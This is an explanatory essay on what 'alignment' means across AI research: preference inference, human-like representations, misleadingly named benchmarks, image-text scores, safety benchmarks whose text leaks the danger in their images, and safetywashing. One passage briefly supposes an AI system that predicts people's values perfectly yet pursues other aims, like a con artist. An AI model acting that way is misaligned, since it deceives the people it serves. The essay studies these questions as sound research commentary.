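To see the difference, suppose the observer watches Alice on three mornings. On two, she can reach the bakery only through the unlocked building, and she gets fast food. On the third, the bakery has an open entrance, and she goes there. Assume that each morning she has a 95% chance of going to her favourite of the places she thinks she can reach, and that the observer starts with no view about which she prefers.

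If the observer assumes she knows about the building, the probability of these three trips is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.045, if she prefers fast food. If she prefers the bakery, it is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.002. The observer therefore becomes 95% confident that she prefers fast food.

Now suppose the observer allows a 50% chance that she doesn't know about the building. If she doesn't know and prefers the bakery, the trips have a probability of 0.95³, or 0.857. Averaged over whether she knows, the probability of the trips is 0.430 if she prefers the bakery and 0.045 if she prefers fast food. The same three trips now make the observer about 90% confident that she prefers the bakery.

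Rane and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with small grid mazes, where some simulated walkers didn't notice gaps in the obstacles. For walkers who preferred the goal behind the gaps, the standard method inferred the wrong preference with high confidence, while the joint method inferred the right one. The researchers also showed the paths to 100 people, 70% of whom inferred the right preference in this hardest case, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three cases.

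They also give a limit on how much worse an observer could do, on the real task, by ignoring the person's understanding:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\big\lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big\rVert_1$$

Here $T$ gives the real probability of each next situation after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $|R|^{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\gamma$ is the weight on future rewards. The first fraction is 90 times the largest reward if $\gamma$ is 0.9, and 9,900 times if it is 0.99. A small misunderstanding could therefore do a lot of harm in a long task, though the formula gives only the worst case.

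### Sharing concepts or knowing about them

The example supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's title might suggest. The successful observer knows that the building is unlocked and allows for Alice not knowing this, so it doesn't share her understanding of the streets. It needs an accurate idea of her concepts, but it doesn't have to share them.

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. Young children often think that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. An adult and a child might therefore disagree about how to share juice fairly. But the adult can work out why the child is upset without believing that the tall glass holds more.

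Human-like concepts could still help. In the maze experiment, the programmers told the observer exactly which misunderstanding to consider, but in real life there are countless possibilities. A system that divides up the world much as people do may be better at guessing which ones are plausible. It may also be better at applying a value it has learned. A self-driving Uber once killed a pedestrian, which *Concept Alignment* attributes to the car having no concept of someone crossing away from a crosswalk. A car that doesn't recognise some pedestrians can't reliably follow a rule against hitting them.

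The same paper connects this argument with cross-modal alignment. It treats models like CLIP as a first step towards shared concepts, because images help connect words with the things they refer to. But it says that similar representations don't guarantee that a model uses concepts as humans do. It also points out that nobody knows whether RLHF, which trains a model's behaviour, encourages human-like concepts.

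### Learning what people approve of

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether human-like representations help a system learn values. They used 50 written descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a storekeeper or paying for a cup of coffee, and no images. People rated each action from 0 to 100 for morality and nine other qualities, including honesty, fairness and popularity. Other people rated how similar the actions were to each other.

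The researchers then obtained similarity scores for the same actions from 20 language models. The correlation between a model's scores and people's ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, with GPT-4 the highest. The researchers gave each model's scores to a simple learning program as its only information about how the actions were related. The program trained on 25 of the actions for 1,000 steps, at each step choosing one of 10 available actions and receiving a rating based on people's judgements. The researchers then tested it on the other 25 actions without further learning.

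The table gives correlations between how human-like the similarity scores were and how well the program did. A "bad" action is one that people rated below 50.

| Quality | Average rating while learning | Bad actions while learning | Average rating on new actions | Bad actions on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
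| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

More human-like scores helped the program judge actions it hadn't tried, for every quality except difficulty, which isn't really a value. The results on safety during learning are less clear. For morality, integrity, compassion and loyalty, programs with more human-like scores took slightly *more* bad actions while learning. Wynn and colleagues explain that these programs took more actions rated just below 50 but far fewer with very low ratings. That could well be an improvement, but the result depends heavily on the cutoff for a bad action.

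The program took about 38 immoral actions in 1,000 steps while learning when it used people's similarity judgements, compared with about 594 when it measured similarity only by the length of the descriptions. This shows that meaningful similarities help, but length is such a poor guide to morality that almost any sensible alternative would do better.

The benefit was much smaller for nine language models that chose actions themselves. The human-likeness of their similarity scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with the average moral rating and −0.16 with the number of immoral actions. Most of the models averaged fewer than one immoral action, which left little room for improvement. Wynn and colleagues think the models took so few immoral actions probably because developers had already trained them extensively on human preferences. If so, ordinary preference training produced good conduct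 on this task without especially human-like representations.

This experiment used no images and DeepMind's did not test values, so neither shows whether human-like *visual* representations lead to better values. A direct test would put an ordinary image encoder and an AligNet-trained one into otherwise identical vision-language models, train both models the same way, and compare their harmful answers and unnecessary refusals.

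### The same understanding can serve opposite aims

Wynn and colleagues' mathematics also shows why good representations aren't enough. Let $y$ be the ratings of the actions the program has tried, $K$ the similarities among those actions, and $K_*$ their similarities to new actions. In the version they analyse, the predicted ratings of the new actions are

$$\hat{y} = K_*^{\top}K^{-1}y$$

Suppose the program has tried two unrelated actions, stealing sweets (rated −2) and returning a lost bicycle (rated +2), where ratings above zero are good. It now has to predict the rating for stealing a bicycle. If this new action has a similarity of 0.8 to stealing sweets and 0.2 to returning a bicycle, the predicted rating is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 2, or −1.2. If the similarities depended more on the bicycle than on the theft, they might be the other way round, and the prediction would be +1.2. Human-like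 similarities therefore help the program generalise from one theft to another.

But if someone reversed the ratings, so that stealing sweets got +2 and returning the bicycle got −2, the first program would predict +1.2 for stealing the bicycle. Changing the sign of $y$ always changes the sign of $\hat{y}$. The similarities that help a program learn what people approve of would therefore help it learn the opposite just as easily. Wynn and colleagues describe human-like representations as helpful but not sufficient for value alignment.

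A familiar objection is that a system may understand people's values and not act on them. A con artist, for example, defrauds people more effectively by understanding what they care about. Wynn and colleagues built their learning program to seek high ratings from people, so it can't fail in this way. A more general AI system might predict those ratings perfectly and still pursue something else. Researchers who use "alignment" in its older sense, to describe a system's aims, worry mostly about that possibility.

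In their 2023 survey of representational alignment, Muttenthaler and colleagues make the broader point that matching representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for matching outputs. They illustrate the first part with quicksort and bubblesort, which sort a list in very different ways but produce the same result. Two systems can also represent things alike but use the representations differently. For example, a developer could train two models with the same frozen image encoder to treat dangerous requests in opposite ways.

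The survey's authors include Rane, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, so supporters of this research accept this limit. The authors still think representations matter, because a system's initial representations constrain what it can easily learn to do. They also mention research that identified directions in a model's internal vectors related to honesty, then pushed the vectors along them to make the model more honest. This is some evidence that changing representations can change behaviour. But the researchers chose a particular behaviour to encourage, which is different from making the model more human-like in general.

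Becoming more human-like doesn't always improve ability, either. The survey reports that models with better object recognition often agree less with people's similarity judgements. It also describes a U-shaped result from Sucholutsky and Griffiths' study of few-shot learning, where a model learns a task from a handful of examples. Models that were very similar to people or very different from them could learn from much less data than those in between. Moving a very unusual model part of the way towards people could therefore make it worse at few-shot learning.

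Human-like representations also contain things that people wouldn't want to pass on. The survey cites research on how people represent social groups, including through stereotypes. A model that accurately reproduced those representations would score well on similarity to people, but it would also have learned their prejudices.

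## Have benchmark scores been misread?

A benchmark scores models on a fixed set of tasks. Some scores have seemed to show more than they did. In the best-documented case, which involved tests of safety with images, the wording of the questions gave away the danger. The tests' names did not cause this problem. A name containing "align" could still mislead people who compare models, because they often see only the score and the benchmark's name, and could expect any of the word's meanings.

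### Benchmarks with similar names

Two unrelated benchmarks share the name AlignBench. The older one is for Chinese language models and contains no images. *AlignBench* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2023) uses 683 written questions and has GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 10 against a reference answer, which counts as an 8. Mathematics, logical reasoning and professional knowledge account for 328 of the questions, or 48%. The others cover role play, writing, advice, basic language tasks and Chinese culture. The researchers screened the questions to be "safe and insensitive", so a model should refuse few or none of them.

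A high AlignBench score therefore means that GPT-4 gave high ratings to a model's answers to difficult, harmless questions in Chinese. This fits the sense of alignment that InstructGPT made popular, in which a model does what its users ask, but it is poor evidence about safety. *YuLan* (2024), the report on an open language model, gives its AlignBench results under the heading "Alignment Benchmarks". Someone who read only the heading might think the model had become safer, but the report attributes the model's lead to a training method that improved its reasoning and command of Chinese.

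The second benchmark tests whether a model can tell true descriptions of an image from false ones. *AlignBench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2025) presented it as a new indicator of "image-text alignment". The same six researchers later published what appears to be the same benchmark as *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026). "HalDec" is short for hallucination detection, which describes the task much better.

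The 2026 version contains about 104,300 sentences, most of them from image descriptions written by other models. Human annotators found mistakes in about 16,800. The model under test rates how well each sentence matches its image, from 0 to 100. The researchers calculate the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. If two true sentences get 90 and 60, and two false ones get 70 and 40, the true sentence has the higher rating in three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

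Gemini-3-Pro did best, with an average of 79.8%. TripletCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to recognise how the parts of a scene fit together, scored 52.0%. A model built for image-text alignment can do badly on a benchmark of image-text alignment because picking the right caption from a batch of unrelated ones is much easier than detecting one wrong colour in an otherwise accurate sentence.

A high score also doesn't mean that a model's own descriptions are accurate. Gemini-3-Pro scored only 54.2% on descriptions it had written itself. Every other model also struggled with those descriptions, so the difficulty is partly that the mistakes are subtle, but the researchers also found that models generally tend to favour their own output.

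Two other benchmarks, AlignMMBench and MM-AlignBench, have names that are easy to confuse with these. AlignMMBench tests models on Chinese-language conversations about images, and a specially trained judge model scores the answers. The ten models in its first round of tests followed instructions easily and described images well, but were weaker at reasoning and at detecting earlier mistakes in a conversation. MM-AlignBench compares models' answers to open-ended questions about images and reports how often each model wins.

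| Benchmark | Material | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| AlignBench (2023) | Written questions in Chinese | GPT-4 rates the answers highly |
| AlignBench (2025), later HalDec-Bench | Images and sentences about them | The model can tell true descriptions from false ones |
| AlignMMBench | Images and conversations in Chinese | A judge model rates the answers highly |
| MM-AlignBench | Images and open-ended questions | A judge prefers the model's answers to another model's |

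MM-AlignBench is the benchmark whose description comes closest to being misleading. Yu and colleagues' survey of preference training describes it as designed to assess "alignment with human values". But its developers aim for alignment with human preference, and their example is a question about the architecture and historical significance of a Gothic building. A model could give the preferred answer by knowing more about architecture. People do value informative answers, but a reader who relied on the survey would probably expect questions about right and wrong.

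No clear case of anyone mistaking one AlignBench for the other has come to light, but a mix-up in, say, a company's sales presentation could have happened without appearing in the research literature. The more likely mistake is to identify the right benchmark but assume that its name describes its contents.

### Scoring generated images

Developers of image-generating models need a quick way to check whether a picture matches its prompt. Many use CLIPScore, although its inventors designed it for captions. Earlier metrics compared a model's caption with captions that people had written. *CLIPScore* (2021) compares the caption with the image itself, using CLIP's vectors. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the formula for an image vector $v$ and a caption vector $c$:

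$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v) = 2.5 \times \max\big(\cos(c,v),\, 0\big)$$

A cosine similarity of 0.30 gives a score of 0.75, and 0.20 gives 0.50. The highest possible score is 2.5, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean the caption is 75% correct. An image and caption that only just met the threshold for LAION-400M would score 0.75.

CLIPScore uses cross-modal alignment to estimate faithfulness or, for generated images, prompt adherence. This isn't conflation, because its inventors compared the scores with people's judgements of captions. The scores matched those judgements better than earlier metrics did. They did less well with news captions, which often depend on facts that a picture can't show, such as a person's name.

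VQAScore puts the matter to a model that answers questions. For a prompt $t$, *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) has the model answer "Does this figure show '$t$'? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability of "Yes":

$$\text{VQAScore}(I,t) = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid I, \text{question about } t)$$

If the prompt is "two blue bottles" and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9, the image scores 0.9. Other scores, such as TIFA, are averages over separate questions about each part of the prompt. An image with three blue bottles might pass on object and colour but fail on number. Its score would be 0.67, which doesn't show which part failed.

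VQAScore can also help select better images. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) used image generators to produce several images for each prompt and kept the one with the highest VQAScore. This raised people's ratings more than selecting by CLIPScore or the other scores did.

### What do the image scores miss?

Word order is one known difficulty. Winoground, an older test, contains 400 sets of two images and two captions, where the captions use the same words in a different order. A score that depends only on which objects are present would be the same for "a bottle on a box" and "a box on a bottle". To pass a set fully, a score must be higher for both correct pairings than for both wrong ones, which would happen with random numbers in one set out of six.

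Negation is another problem. NegBench pairs each of 5,914 images with four captions, some of which describe what is absent, as in "a shelf with no bottles". *DEPICT* (2026), which introduced a new score for prompt adherence in October, still includes both tests in its evaluation, so researchers evidently don't consider these problems solved.

Better image generators also make errors that are harder to detect. Saito and colleagues tested how well models could spot mismatches between generated images and their descriptions. GPT-5's AUROC was 84.9% for images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 but 67.4% for images from Gemini 3 Pro Image. The largest Llama-4 model fell from 83.0% to 65.4%. The models gave ratings from 0 to 100 instead of a probability of "Yes", so this isn't an exact test of VQAScore, but the judgement is much the same. An automatic score could therefore become less informative when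 developers use it to compare better generators. In the wider tests, the models were worst at detecting errors about numbers and the direction something was facing.

Even a score with none of these faults would still measure only whether an image matched its prompt. If someone asks for a hundred pictures of "a doctor" and every one shows a man, each picture fully matches the prompt, and the bias is visible only in the whole set.

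*Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023) is a good example of how to report alignment scores. It introduced HEIM, a benchmark that scores 12 qualities separately: text-image alignment, realism, aesthetics, originality, reasoning, knowledge, bias, toxicity, fairness, robustness, performance in several languages, and efficiency. Different models led on different qualities. DALL-E 2 was strong on text-image alignment, while minDALL-E and Safe Stable Diffusion stood out for limiting bias and toxicity. Anyone who chose a model by its "alignment" score alone would have missed these differences, but HEIM lists the other scores alongside it.

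Researchers interested in values have used HEIM without confusing the two meanings of "alignment". *Ethical-Lens* (2024), which presents a method for preventing misuse of image generators, measured value alignment with HEIM's checks for nudity, other unsuitable content and watermarks. It left out HEIM's "text-image alignment" entry, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

Some papers use wording that comes close to presenting prompt adherence as alignment with people. *ODC* (2026), a paper on making images follow prompts more closely, introduces a benchmark called COALBench-300 to test the "semantic alignment between text-to-image models and user intent". OpenAI and the developers of LLaVA used the word "intent" when they wrote about models' conduct. But three language models proposed the 300 prompts in COALBench-300 and the researchers selected the final set, so there are no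 users whose intentions anyone could check. In practice, "user intent" means the text of the prompt. *GenAI-Bench* similarly reports higher "human alignment ratings", meaning that people thought the images matched their prompts better.

Neither paper claims that its models share people's values or avoid harm. Someone who read "human alignment ratings" in a summary could easily draw that conclusion, but the papers use this ambiguous phrase for something they measured.

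### Safety tests that don't need the image

In 2024, Hu and colleagues tried to explain why earlier research had found that safety training with text alone worked about as well for vision-language models as safety training with images. The finding was surprising because pictures can contain dangers that no text mentions, and one would expect a model whose safety training used only text to miss some of them.

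Hu and colleagues found the explanation in the tests, where the text of a question can reveal the danger in its image. They call this visual safety information leakage. One item paired a picture of gambling with a question that mentioned an online gambling site, so a model could refuse it without using the picture.

To measure the leak, they gave items from four datasets to LlamaGuard3-11B-Vision, a classifier that judges whether text and images are harmful. They first gave it the image and question together, then the question alone. Let $R_1$ be the share of all items that it judged harmful with the image, and $R_2$ the share that it judged harmful both with and without the image. The difference, $R_1 - R_2$, is the share that it judged harmful only with the image. The last column below shows that difference divided by $R_1$. All figures are percentages.

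| Dataset | Harmful with image ($R_1$) | Harmful with and without image ($R_2$) | Harmful only with image | As a share of harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 54.80 | 54.40 | 0.40 | 0.7 |
| JailbreakV | 65.36 | 65.00 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| HarmBench (with images) | 30.91 | 30.00 | 0.91 | 2.9 |
| VLSafe | 91.35 | 91.08 | 0.27 | 0.3 |

Under 1% of the items in each dataset needed the image. But the classifier can miss harmful items. It labelled fewer than a third of the HarmBench items harmful, and some of the others may have been dangerous because of their images. So the real share that depends on images could be higher, though it would have to be far higher for the datasets to be good tests of whether a model recognises visual danger.

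Hu and colleagues then compared kinds of safety training. These are some of their results for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. The first three columns give the percentage of answers that a classifier judged safe, and MM-Vet tests general ability with images.

| Safety training | JailbreakV | SafeBench | VLSafe | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 51.07 | 50.61 | 25.32 | 29.82 |
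| Image-text examples | 81.93 | 99.20 | 95.95 | 25.77 |
| Image-text DPO | 97.14 | 96.60 | 99.91 | 27.43 |
| Text-only examples | 95.75 | 96.40 | 99.64 | 30.64 |
| Text-only DPO | 90.07 | 90.60 | 98.02 | 30.22 |
| Text-only "unlearning" | 95.18 | 99.80 | 99.46 | 0 |

Ordinary training on text-only examples came within 1.4 points of DPO with images on all three safety tests. It also left the model slightly better on MM-Vet. From these results alone, it would be reasonable to conclude that safety training doesn't need images.

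The last row shows a separate problem. A useless model can get an excellent safety score if the test contains only harmful requests. "Unlearning", which trains a model to stop producing certain content, seems to have damaged this one badly. It tended to repeat itself and scored zero on two of the four tests of general ability, yet the classifier judged nearly all its answers on the safety tests to be safe.

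### A test without the leak

Hu and colleagues built VLSBench to remove the leak. They had models write harmful questions about images or image descriptions, then had GPT-4o rewrite each question so that the text sounded harmless. Where they had only a description, they used Stable Diffusion to generate the image. A model and human reviewers then removed pairs that didn't match or weren't dangerous. The benchmark has 2,241 pairs in six categories, including violence and privacy. One pair combines an image of drugs and syringes with a question about getting "fast results with this equipment", which could be about a home gym if read without the image.

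On these pairs, models with text-only safety training fell behind models trained with images. The benchmark was difficult for all the models, which ranged from 2 billion to 78 billion parameters, and for GPT-4o. Newer models may do much better, but the change in the ranking matters more than the scores because it shows that the earlier tests missed a real difference between the two kinds of training.

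VLSBench contains no safe pairs, so it can't measure whether a model refuses too often. Paired images like the camera and rifle in Wu and colleagues' dataset could test for both problems.

The leak may also help explain why researchers have disagreed about text-only training. In experiments by Lee, Kim and colleagues, DPO with text-only safety preferences barely reduced harmful answers on tests with images. If the text in those tests gave away less of the danger, that could explain the disagreement, but so could differences in the models and training data.

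The test design caused the misreading, not the word "alignment". The mistaken inference was roughly that because a model refuses nearly all harmful requests that come with images, it recognises danger in images. That inference is just as convincing without the word. Hu and colleagues do write about "textual alignment" and "multimodal alignment", but replacing both terms with "safety training" would not remove the error. Tests that have nothing to do with safety can have the same flaw, as the MMMU-Pro results without images showed.

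### Does an alignment score measure general ability?

A benchmark can also mislead by measuring a model's general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to mean presenting improvements in general ability as improvements in safety, and proposes a way to check whether a particular benchmark makes this easy.

They start with a table $B$ of models' scores on ordinary ability tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and rescale each test to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then find the set of weights $p$ that spreads the models out as much as possible when the scores are combined. This is the first principal component. The capability score of model $i$ is

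$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_j B_{ij}\,p_j$$

With two equally weighted tests, each weight would be about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both would have a capability score of 1.41. Ren and colleagues used 12 tests for text models, and the single capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models.

The last step is to rank the models by capability and by their safety score, and to calculate the Spearman correlation between the rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and there are $n$ models without ties,

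$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 4, so the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. You could predict these models' safety ranking fairly well from their capability ranking.

Among text chat models, MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that a language model grades, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, had a 62.1% correlation. Their correlations with the amount of computing used in training were almost the same, at 79.8% and 61.5%. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By this measure, these two common benchmarks of alignment with human preferences closely resemble ability tests.

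Preference training can't explain all of the correlation between capability and benchmark scores. Developers of more capable models may also do more preference training, which would produce a correlation even if the benchmarks measured something distinct from capability. But the correlation for MT-Bench was still 64.2% among base models, which hadn't been fine-tuned for chat, and some of the best base models outscored many chat models.

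A benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate strongly with capability. If more capable models give fewer dangerous answers by accident, that is a benefit. But a higher score is then weak evidence that a developer has done anything for safety beyond building a more capable model. A low correlation isn't enough to show that a benchmark measures safety, because random scores would also have a low correlation with capability.

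The word "aligned" probably causes some of the misreading. If a developer announced that a new model had improved at "giving answers people prefer", few would take it as news about safety, but "better aligned" sounds like a safety claim. The confusion is between being helpful and being safe, both of which people count as value alignment. It has nothing to do with matching images and text.

### Nobody has settled this for vision-language models

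Ren and colleagues' figures for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena don't cover vision-language benchmarks. The vision models in their paper are image classifiers, whose ability it measures only by accuracy on ImageNet.

The closest equivalents are partial. The project page for *AlignBench* (2025), the benchmark of image descriptions, reported that scores were "highly correlated" with those on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images. The 2026 paper qualifies this. It still reports an overall correlation, but Qwen3-VL-235B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B beat Llama-4 on MMMU and lost to it at detecting false descriptions. This suggests that the benchmark measures something MMMU doesn't, though comparing scores with one ability test is much less thorough than comparing them with 12.

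*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* collects language models' scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics alongside a measure of how well their representations match those of vision models. Comparing the two could show whether this cross-modal alignment rises with ability, but the comparison isn't designed to measure values or safety.

No study seems to have applied the full method to benchmarks of value alignment for vision-language models. Doing so would be fairly easy, since it would require only scores for a few dozen models on several image-based ability tests and on benchmarks such as MM-AlignBench, POPE and VLSBench. One might guess that MM-AlignBench tracks ability closely, because knowledgeable answers tend to win. VLSBench is harder to predict, since recognising a hidden danger takes ability but refusing a question doesn't. Ren and colleagues found that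 such guesses are often wrong, which is why they want every new safety benchmark to report its correlation with ability.

### How safety benchmarks work now

A broader review suggests that narrow tests are still normal. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks the developers had defined in advance, and 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

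Pass rates can mislead even when the test items are good, because some harmful requests are far more common than others. The review proposes multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests:

$$\text{estimated exposure} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

It illustrates this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and estimates of prevalence from a collection of real chatbot conversations. Applying the formula to the review's figures gives these results:

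| Category | Refusal rate | Share of all requests | Unrefused requests per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The paper gives about 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content, but these results don't follow from its formula and may have been swapped. Either way, broadly similar refusal rates lead to very different numbers of unrefused requests. The estimate assumes that the benchmark's requests resemble real ones, and it treats every failure in a category as equally bad.

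The review's finding most relevant to misreading is that only 34% of the benchmarks explicitly state which risks they leave out. Readers of the older image benchmarks would have learned most of what they needed to know from a note that "the text alone reveals the danger in nearly every item." The review covers safety tests of all kinds, many without images, and doesn't count how many current benchmarks have this problem. Developers can check their own benchmarks by rerunning the questions without the images.

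## Have safety claims gone beyond what was measured?

Even a sound test can fail to support the claims researchers base on it. If a model describes photographs more accurately and a paper calls it "better aligned", some readers will conclude that the model is safer. But papers can also exaggerate without using an ambiguous word, so it helps to decide in advance which exaggerations to attribute to the word "alignment".

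### A substitution test

The first step is to establish what a paper's title and abstract say is aligned, what the training data rewarded, what the researchers measured, and whether that included harm. Harm here means answers that are abusive or help someone do something dangerous or illegal.

The second step is to replace "alignment" in the paper's main claim with the property that the researchers measured. If the claim no longer sounds like a safety claim, the ambiguity of "alignment" inflated it. If it still sounds like one, either the researchers measured safety or another word in the claim gives that impression.

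LLaVA-RLHF's developers claimed more than they measured. They presented better scores for truthfulness about photographs as better alignment with human values, but those scores support only a claim about truthfulness. ReGap's developers counted unsafe answers, so their safety claim matches what they measured.

The test relies on judgement about what sounds like a safety claim. It also catches only overstated safety claims, so it would miss the gap in a paper's argument that more accurate captions show a better match between representations.

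### Seven papers

The seven papers compared here all use preference training and have "alignment" or "aligning" in the title or abstract. Four mainly address hallucination. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) trains models on people's corrections of false statements about images. *Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SIMA, in which a model judges its own answers. The others are Re-Align, by Xing and colleagues, and *Beyond Seeing* (2026), which tests whether training should take account of how serious a hallucination is.

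The other three papers measured harm separately. *SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presented a large set of safety preferences. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected separate judgements of helpfulness and safety. In *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), people scored answers for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics.

These papers illustrate different cases and aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how common overstated claims are.

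| Paper | What it says is aligned | What the training rewarded | What the researchers measured | Harm in the main results? | After the substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | "Behavior", to make models "trustworthy" | Corrected descriptions | Hallucination, helpfulness | No | Still sounds like a safety claim, because of "trustworthy" |
| SIMA | "Visual and language modalities" | Answers closer to a reference answer | Hallucination, general questions about images | No | Never sounded like one |
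| Re-Align | "Multimodal LLMs" | Answers without invented details | Hallucination, general questions about images | No | Borderline |
| *Beyond Seeing* | Answers about images | Answers with fewer or less serious errors | Hallucination, coverage of the image | No | Never sounded like one |
| SPA-VL | Safety | Harmless and helpful answers | Unsafe answers, helpfulness, general ability | Yes | Still a safety claim |
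| Safe RLHF-V | Safety | Helpful answers, with a limit on harm | Safety, helpfulness | Yes | Still a safety claim |
| MM-RLHF | Models with "human preferences" | Helpful, faithful and ethical answers | 27 benchmarks, plus a safety test | Yes | Still a safety claim |

### RLHF-V and "trustworthy" models

RLHF-V's full title describes progress towards "trustworthy" models through "behavior alignment", but the behavior it covers is narrow. People corrected the false parts of models' answers, and the training gave those parts extra weight. According to the survey of preference training by Yu and colleagues, the dataset had about 1,400 corrected examples. Of these, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions and 16.5% numbers, and most of the rest concerned attributes and actions.

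With "alignment" replaced, the title describes making models trustworthy by reducing hallucinations. That still sounds like a safety claim, so the word "alignment" isn't the main problem.

RLHF-V's developers didn't test for harm in their main experiments, but Ji and colleagues later did. They applied RLHF-V to three models and had GPT-4o compare each modified model's answers with the original's on five sets of safety questions. A win rate of 0.5 means neither model was better. The RLHF-V versions had safety win rates below 0.5 in at least 11 of the 15 comparisons. On SPA-VL's questions, for example, their win rates were 0.341, 0.322 and 0.406. The clearest exception was LLaVA-1.5 on MM-SafetyBench, where the RLHF-V version had a win rate of 0.687.

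Ji and colleagues compared RLHF-V with their own method, and some of the differences were too small to mean much. Still, nothing in their results suggests that correcting hallucinations makes a model safer in general.

The best defense of RLHF-V is that its abstract states its subject clearly: hallucination, which it says makes models untrustworthy in high-stakes uses. The paper's examples are guiding blind people and driving. A model that tells a blind person there is a pedestrian crossing where there isn't one is untrustworthy in the ordinary sense of the word, regardless of how it responds to requests for bomb-making instructions.

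Later descriptions of a method are sometimes broader than the original one. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) describes LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V as using RLHF to improve alignment with "human intent", which could include almost anything a user wants. Summaries can also leave safety out. Nguyen and colleagues' overview lists MM-RLHF's tasks as conversation, reading text, mathematics, hallucination and video, although MM-RLHF's developers also built a separate safety benchmark.

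### Self-training for "modality alignment"

Wang and colleagues took 17,000 questions from LLaVA's training data and had LLaVA-1.5 answer each one twice, once by always choosing the most probable next word and once with some randomness. The same model then compared its two answers with a reference answer and chose the better one. The researchers instructed it to judge whether each answer accurately described objects, their relationships and their attributes. They then trained the model on the resulting pairs using DPO.

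The criteria deliberately keep safety out of the decision. Wang and colleagues explain that without these criteria, the model might prefer an answer for its format or "harmlessness" rather than its understanding of the image. This is a sensible way to train faithfulness, but it gives no reason to expect safer answers to harmful requests.

With SIMA, the share of the smaller LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 50.8% to 40.9%, and the model's average performance on 14 benchmarks rose by 7.5%. In later tests by Xing and colleagues, SIMA barely changed the score on one version of POPE (88.14 before, 88.10 after) and slightly lowered the overall score on HallusionBench, another hallucination test, from 46.32 to 45.27.

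SIMA's abstract also claims "superior modality alignment". As with POVID, the tests score the model's answers, so they don't show whether its image and text representations match better. The claim can be defended because many researchers now use "modality alignment" loosely to mean that a model's answers make proper use of an image, which SIMA's tests do measure. The abstract makes no claim about safety.

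Re-Align is harder to classify. It claims to be a step in "aligning multimodal LLMs", which on its own could easily suggest safer conduct, and it also promises "more reliable" applications in its abstract. After the substitution, the claim sounds much less like one about safety. But the abstract mentions hallucination in its second sentence, so the phrase is more likely to mislead someone who reads nothing else.

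*Beyond Seeing* shows that a paper can use "alignment" freely without overstating its results. It reports that training versions of LLaVA on 8,386 preference pairs reduced the share of answers with a hallucination on AMBER from 35.9% to between 25.1% and 26.9%. The abstract also reports that the trained models covered less of each image and that the original model scored best on the hardest version of POPE. It concludes that the improvement depends on the benchmark and that the paper's severity-aware method isn't uniformly better than the alternatives.

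### Papers that measured harm

SPA-VL contains 100,788 examples, each with an image, a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. GPT-4V chose the preferred answers for their harmlessness and helpfulness. Training on SPA-VL reduced LLaVA-1.5's rate of unsafe answers from 44.15% to zero on 265 test questions covering 53 kinds of harm. On MM-SafetyBench, which other researchers built, training with DPO reduced the average rate of successful attacks from 20.54% to 0.6%. These results support the claim of better "safety alignment".

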